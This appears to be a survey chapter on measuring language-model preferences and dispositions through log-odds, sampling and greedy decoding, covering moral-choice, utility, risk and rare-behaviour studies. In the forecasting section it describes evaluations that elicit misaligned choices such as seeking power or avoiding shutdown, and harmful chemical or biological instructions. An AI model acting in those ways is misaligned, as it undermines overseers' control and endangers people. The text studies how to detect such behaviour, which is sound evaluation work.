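*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of measuring how often a model chooses an action. The researchers gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with an obvious answer and 680 without one, each with two possible actions. They asked about each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. For each form, they sampled several answers at temperature 1 and sorted them by action, then averaged each action's share over the six forms. Greedy decoding would have lost most of this information. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses the same measure.

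An average share of 0.60 can result from very different behaviour. A model might choose the first action 60% of the time in all six forms, or 90% of the time in three forms and 30% in the other three. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish these cases with two more measures, one for how much the answers vary between forms and one for how uncertain the model is within each form. They caution that a model is hard to interpret if it is confident within each form but changes its answer between forms.

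Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, but some had clear preferences, and several commercial models agreed closely with one another. Differences in sharpness can't explain this agreement, because it is about which action each model favors. How clear a model's preferences are is less informative, because chat models tend to have more concentrated probabilities than base models, as in the marble problems described earlier. A model could look more decided about euthanasia or white lies simply because its training sharpened all its answers.

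Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much stronger claim. They asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, for pairs from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". They repeated the questions in both orders, pooled the counts, and fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has an average utility and its own amount of noise. If two outcomes differ by $d$ in average utility, and their noise has standard deviations $w_1$ and $w_2$, the one with the higher average wins with probability

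$$\Phi(d/w), \qquad w = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and $w$ is the combined noise. A probability of 0.60 implies a gap in utility of 0.25 times the combined noise, so the same 0.60 can come from a small gap with little noise or a large gap with a lot of it.

They found that larger models were more decisive, that their choices rarely formed cycles, and that the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense".

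Pooling the answers from both orders makes a strongly position-biased model look almost indifferent. If larger models are less affected by position, they will seem more decisive even if their preferences are no stronger. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is better to record a distribution of choices than a single answer, because people's judgements also vary with framing. This is a good reason to ask in both orders, but it doesn't address the problem with pooling.

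Sharpness can also explain some of the decline in cycles. Suppose a model has a consistent ranking of three outcomes and follows it with probability $p$ in each pair. Its three sampled choices form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of following the ranking | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

The ranking is equally coherent in the last three rows. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. This is strong evidence that those models rank options consistently, because a model whose choice for each pair was arbitrary but always the same would produce cycles 25% of the time. But the result doesn't show that smaller models have less coherent rankings, since their choices may depart more often from rankings that are equally coherent.

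A newer study with the same method shows how little the strength of a preference can affect the final result. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten samples per pair at temperature 1. With so few samples, an option whose true probability is 0.60 loses the count 17% of the time and ties another 20%, though fitting one model to all the pairs averages out much of this noise. The study judges whether the preferences are coherent only by checking whether the fitted and observed probabilities fall on the same side of 0.50. The check would give the same result if every observed 0.60 were 0.99.

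*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) records which of two actions each model chose in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and counts how often the choices favoured or neglected values such as truthfulness. It doesn't measure the strength of a preference, so a choice with a probability split of 51 to 49 counts as much as one at 99 to 1. On truthfulness, GPT-4 Turbo scored +9.4% and Mixtral 8x7B scored −9.7%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore sided with truthfulness more often, but the scores don't show that either model cares about it strongly. If many of the choices were near-ties, small changes in wording could also move these scores considerably.

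Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured risk attitudes without using token probabilities. They gave six models three tasks: flying a drone in wind, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and investing money. In each task, the model rated how risky the situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to bold. They fitted a curve that predicts the action from the stated risk. The curve's height measures how bold the model is in general, and its slope measures how strongly the model's actions respond to risk.

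Five of the six models kept almost the same order of boldness across the tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models' order by slope changed from task to task. This resembles Buchanan and Foster's results, in which rankings were much more stable than strengths. The evidence is modest because there were only six models, and the perfect agreement that Sun and colleagues report depends on leaving one of them out.

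The slope also has the same problem as the scale $\kappa$. A steep slope may mean that a model applies its rule consistently, even if the risk matters little to it. The fitted slope grows without limit as a model's actions become perfectly predictable from its stated risk. Models differ in this consistency, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing the same action in 99.7% of trials with a similar stated risk, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4.

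## Do log-odds predict what the model will do?

Log-odds could be useful even if they measure neither belief nor strength of preference, as long as they predict behaviour. What a tester usually wants to predict is a disposition, which is how a model tends to behave over a stated range of prompts and settings. "The model favours the first response" doesn't describe a disposition until somebody adds which prompts, which temperature, and whether the model reasons before it answers. With those details filled in, a disposition is an average:

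$$\text{disposition} = \text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } P(\text{behaviour} \mid x, \text{settings})$$

If the answer is a single token and the software samples at temperature 1, log-odds of 0.405 on one prompt give one term of this average exactly. Any further prediction is an extrapolation, for example from the letter a model picks to the answer it would write, or from one prompt to the prompts of a million users. Researchers have tested several of these extrapolations, with mixed results.

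### From the first token to the written answer

The usual shortcut for multiple-choice questions is to check which option letter is most likely to be the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this letter with the answer the model then wrote under greedy decoding. It tested six chat models and used a trained classifier to sort the written replies by option. The table gives the results on MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects.

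| Model | First-token pick differs from written answer | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Mismatches can arise when a chat model opens with "Sure" or a refusal instead of a letter. On 414 opinion-poll questions, the mismatch for the smallest Llama model reached 66.2%, and refusals caused much of it. The top letter was also easily affected by the prompt's example of the answer format. When the example was "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat's top letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

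*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that when the first token and the written answer disagree, the written answer is also more stable. The study shuffled the options and measured the entropy of each model's answers. For Gemma 7B, whose first token and text disagreed 56.8% of the time, the entropy was 0.87 bits for the first token and 0.56 for the text. For Mistral 7B v0.2, where they disagreed 10.2% of the time, both were 0.52. Part of the problem was that the first token often wasn't the letter, because Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:" and the Llama models with a space. Reading the letter a token or two later helped slightly, but the text still did better.

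These models are old and mostly small, so the percentages are outdated, but it is still worth checking how much probability falls on the permitted letters. If almost all of it does, as with the prompt that Fei and colleagues used, the first token is the start of the real answer, and a mismatch can arise only if the rest of the reply contradicts it.

### Writing a sentence and judging it

Measures can disagree even when the tester reads the right token. Pasternak's comparison of seventeen newer models, described in the first section, also included a yes/no test, which asked the model whether a single sentence was acceptable. Models generally did better when asked to name the better of two sentences, especially the larger models. When the emphasis marks were random symbols, the yes/no answers fell to roughly chance, but every model still scored above chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities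 of the sentences themselves. Whether a model seems to have learned how emphasis works can therefore depend on the test.

Pasternak suggests, loosely, that scoring a sentence tests production and that forced choice tests comprehension. If so, the log-odds between two strings better predict what a model will write, and a forced choice better predicts how it will judge two texts that somebody else supplies, for instance when it grades students' answers. Pasternak bases the suggestion on a single feature of language, and proposes testing it on other text that models rarely produce, such as non-standard dialects and obviously false statements.

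### From choices to actions

Newer models also answer differently when they have no options to choose from. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers, each from the same model answering the same news question with and without options. Without options, scores fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

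Removing the options can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models and found that MMLU scores were 9.2 percentage points higher with multiple choice than with free answers. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the models did better when they answered freely. All five then gave safe answers at least 97.5% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 did so 90.0% of the time with multiple choice. Some of the free answers may have counted as safe because they hedged, and the study couldn't determine how many.

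For preferences, forced choices predict other forced choices very well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including animals and government policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and no model fell below 88.9% in any area. But the paper argues that there is a gap between such utilities and behaviour.

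Other studies also find that choices in one kind of task carry over poorly to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, both from the one-shot decisions that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences and from strategic games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the one-shot decisions, but the weights from the games were much lower. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, finds that models that answer explicit value questions consistently are less consistent when measured by the probabilities they assign to replies to everyday queries. The suggested reason is that explicit wording lets a model recognise what the question is testing and give a socially desirable answer.

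Choices with consequences seem to be better predictors of what a model will do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a model's trade-offs from decisions with uncertain outcomes, and reports that these trade-offs describe its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious tasks, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Social Priors* (2026) borrows this design and tells the model that it must complete the task it chooses, but reads the choice from the probabilities of the two answer letters, with the tasks presented in both orders. This gives a log-odds for a choice with a consequence, but a tester should still check that the model then does the task it chose.

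There is also some evidence that models show preferences without being given an explicit choice. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Overall, though, log-odds from a forced choice seem to be good evidence about similar forced choices but weak evidence about what the model does when it isn't given a set of options.

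### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning first, and the probability of its final answer depends on what that chain contains. Suppose 60% of its chains end in A, each with a probability of 0.99 on the label A, and the other 40% end in B with a probability of 0.99 on B. The overall probability of A is

$$P(A) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

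A tester who reads the label's probability after a single chain gets log-odds of either 4.6 or −4.6, which looks like near-certainty. The log-odds for the model's overall behaviour are 0.40, about the same as in the running example. Greedy decoding doesn't solve this, because it produces the same chain every time, which may end in B even though most chains end in A.

The tester therefore has to sample many chains. Reading the label's exact probability at the end of each chain, instead of noting the letter, hardly reduces the number needed. With 100 chains, the 95% margin of error is 9.4 percentage points using the probabilities and 9.6 using the letters, because nearly all the variation is between chains.

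It also matters what the tester averages. Averaging the log-odds of the chains gives 0.92, or a probability of 0.71, which is wrong. The average of the probabilities gives the correct 0.598. (For the two orders of a forced choice, averaging log-odds made sense because the aim was to remove the effect of position. Here the variation between chains is part of the behaviour.)

Some methods for saving computation are unsuitable for this purpose. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes versions of majority voting that stop sampling once the votes so far agree. They reach an answer with fewer samples, but in the example the first three chains agree 28% of the time, and a tester who stopped there would report that the model always gives the same answer.

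*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) presents a way to find when a chain settles the answer. It cuts the chain off at various points, samples many continuations from each, and counts the final answers, with a separate category for replies that contain no readable answer. In the example, about 60% of continuations from the start would end in A, compared with 99% or 1% of continuations from just before the label. The study samples with a top-p limit of 0.9, so its estimates apply to that setting and not to the model's full distribution.

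Testers can also switch the reasoning off. *Represented but misread* (2026), which asks models in German whether a human or an AI wrote a text, closes the reasoning block while it is still empty, so the next word is the answer. This gives exact log-odds from one run per order of the options. But they describe the model without its reasoning, which may not be how anybody uses it. Buchanan and Foster's estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell by almost half when the model reasoned first. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) asks the same forced-choice questions with reasoning on and off, which seems safest when the tester doesn't know which setting users will choose.

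### Behaviour below the greedy threshold

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1 time in 10,000 at temperature 1. A tester using greedy decoding will never see that answer, no matter how many runs they make, but it should appear about 100 times in a million sampled queries.

Sampling 1,000 replies helps little, because the harmful answer has only a 10% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 harmful answers in a million. A tester with access to the probabilities can get the log-odds, −9.2, from a single run if the harmful answer has a known wording. If it has many wordings, no single log-odds includes them all.

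Greedy tests also miss gradual change. Suppose further training raises the second response's probability from 0.1% to 30%. The greedy choice is the first response before and after, but among a million sampled replies the second response goes from about 1,000 to 300,000. Its log-odds rise from −6.9 to −0.85, almost nine tenths of the way to a tie. A little more training of the same kind would flip the greedy choice, and a developer who ran only greedy tests would see a sudden change in behaviour even though the log-odds had been rising throughout.

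General sharpening can't explain a rise like this, because it would have made the less likely response even rarer. Sharpening is more often a confounder when the response that rises was already common. Jang and colleagues found that the difference between tuned models and their base versions grows with the size of the tuning update, so a common response may become more common after training only because probabilities became more concentrated overall.

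### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use probabilities from a small test to predict failures that the test is too small to show. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour being tested. Much of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how high those probabilities will go as the number of queries grows.

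Their method comes from the statistics of extreme values. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the straight line implies

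$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the fitted line.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ fell by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as $n$ grew tenfold from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 should then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

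To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, mostly by computing the probability of one specific harmful text or of a keyword in it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets of queries.

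In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions such as "you are a medical assistant") and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the average error as a power of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was typically off by a factor of 10. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

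| Forecast | Their method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries whose keyword probability passes a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful text (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of the misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned action the likelier one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

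An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, which is not very precise, although 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method is usually decent but sometimes very wrong. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they give developers false reassurance.

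The last row is the most relevant to greedy choices. With two possible actions, the misaligned one becomes the greedy choice when its probability passes 0.5. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only from test sets in which no system prompt had passed that point. A greedy test on the same sets would have recorded no misaligned choices and given no basis for a forecast. The probabilities predicted, to within about a factor of 11, how often the choice would flip. This is probably the best evidence that log-odds below the threshold contain information about future behaviour.

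The method is less direct when a behaviour can be worded in many ways. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the behaviour. Forecasts of whether the worst query would pass 0.5 were right 75% of the time. The researchers caution that the forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest scores in the test, that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts, and that they didn't study what happens when users' queries differ from the test queries. The last limitation seems the most serious, because people who want to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it.

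### Rare outputs under greedy decoding

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, keep greedy decoding and vary the input instead. They estimate how often an input drawn at random from a defined distribution makes the model output a particular token. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in the choice of input.

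The two measures can give very different answers for the same model. If the model gave the two responses probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on every prompt, the second response would have a probability of 0 by Wu and Hilton's measure and 0.40 by Jones and colleagues'. If the second response were instead nearly certain on one prompt in a million and practically impossible on the rest, both measures would put its probability at about one in a million. A developer needs Wu and Hilton's measure if the product runs at temperature zero, and Jones and colleagues' if it samples.

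Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as English words in random order. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method then got only 65,536 runs, too few for simple counting to be of any use. They tried two types of method:

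- Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If 10% of the altered inputs produce the token, and these inputs are on average 100,000 times less common in the original distribution, the estimate is 1 in a million.
- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and estimates from its internal numbers how often the token would come out on top. The better version splits the internal numbers for each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

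Importance sampling did best, and recombination came next. The simplest version of extrapolation recorded how far the target's logit fell below the top logit on each input, fitted a bell curve to these gaps, and calculated how often the gap would close. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. These gaps are log-odds, so a tester who knows their average and spread on ordinary prompts still can't tell how often the greedy choice will flip on very unusual ones. Jones and colleagues had the same problem when they used a bell curve.

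Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is artificial, because the inputs are strings of unrelated tokens and the behaviour is a single token. More recent methods estimate how often larger models give harmful replies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically pause sampling and shift the remaining effort to the partial replies that look most likely to become harmful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and corrects for the difference. It warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered version rarely produces a type of failure that the original model produces.

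### Measuring a propensity

A disposition doesn't have to be about one behaviour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure general tendencies, which they call propensities, such as an aversion to risk or a readiness to answer without knowing. They place each model at a point $\theta$ on a scale for the propensity. More of a capability always helps with a task, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity, so each task has an ideal band from $b_l$ to $b_u$. The probability of success is

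$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $r$ is half the width of the band and $a$ sets how steeply success falls off at its edges. With $a = 1$ and a band from −2 to 4, a model in the middle succeeds every time, one at either edge about 52% of the time, and one at −2.79 about 26% of the time.

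The researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities and estimated $\theta$ for twelve models from which questions each model got right. Llama 3.2 had the most extreme default, at −2.79 on the risk scale, which means strongly risk-seeking. They also told each model to be more or less biased, in steps from −3 to +3. The correlation between the instructed levels and the estimates was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, but only 0.12 for Nemotron's introversion. A tester who measures a propensity under one system prompt therefore can't assume it holds under another.

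Knowing the propensities slightly improved predictions of whether a model would answer a question correctly. On six existing tests, such as law-school entrance questions, adding them to information about capabilities raised the AUROC by 0.019 for tests left out of the fitting and by only 0.0015 for tests included in it. The data record only whether each answer was right or wrong, so a narrow choice counts as much as a clear one. Using the log-odds of each answer might give more precise estimates from the same questions, but that would need testing.

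### What a sound report contains

A report of a choice between two responses should let the reader see both the size of the lead and the conditions under which it holds. For the running example, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Log-odds in both orders, main wording | 0.70 with the first response listed first, 0.10 with it listed second; average 0.40 |
| Paraphrases | Five wordings, with order-averaged log-odds of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73 |
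| Probability on the permitted labels | At least 0.99 for every prompt |
| Sampled frequency | 239 of 400 replies (60%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 65%) |
| Decoding setting | Temperature 1, no tokens removed, reasoning off |
| Greedy choice | First response on 8 of the 10 prompts |

The greedy choice flips on the two prompts where the lead is smaller than the effect of position. A reader who saw only the last row might mistake this for an 80% preference.

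*Represented but misread* adds up the probabilities of each label's spellings, and for each spelling it includes the probability that the word ends there. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which examines how models pick a number, needs a similar correction because otherwise the probability of "1" would include that of "14". It also shows why researchers should report the total probability of the permitted answers. When the range was 1 to 30, the tuned models it kept gave valid bare numbers a total probability of 0.211 to nearly 1, and one setup it excluded gave them less than 0.0001.

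The interval of 55% to 65% covers only the randomness in sampling replies to these ten prompts. To generalize to other wordings, the tester has to treat the five paraphrases as a sample of possible ones. Their average log-odds are 0.41, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.71, or probabilities from 0.52 to 0.67. The tester could narrow that interval by adding paraphrases, but not by sampling more replies to the same prompts.

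For a reasoning model, the report should give the number of reasoning chains sampled and average their probabilities, not their log-odds. If the provider doesn't release token probabilities, the tester can estimate the log-odds for each order of the two responses by counting how often the model picks each one, and should state any temperature the provider imposes. If the claim is about how the model acts, not just which label it picks, the report should also include a sample of free replies or completed tasks and the share that agree with the forced choice.
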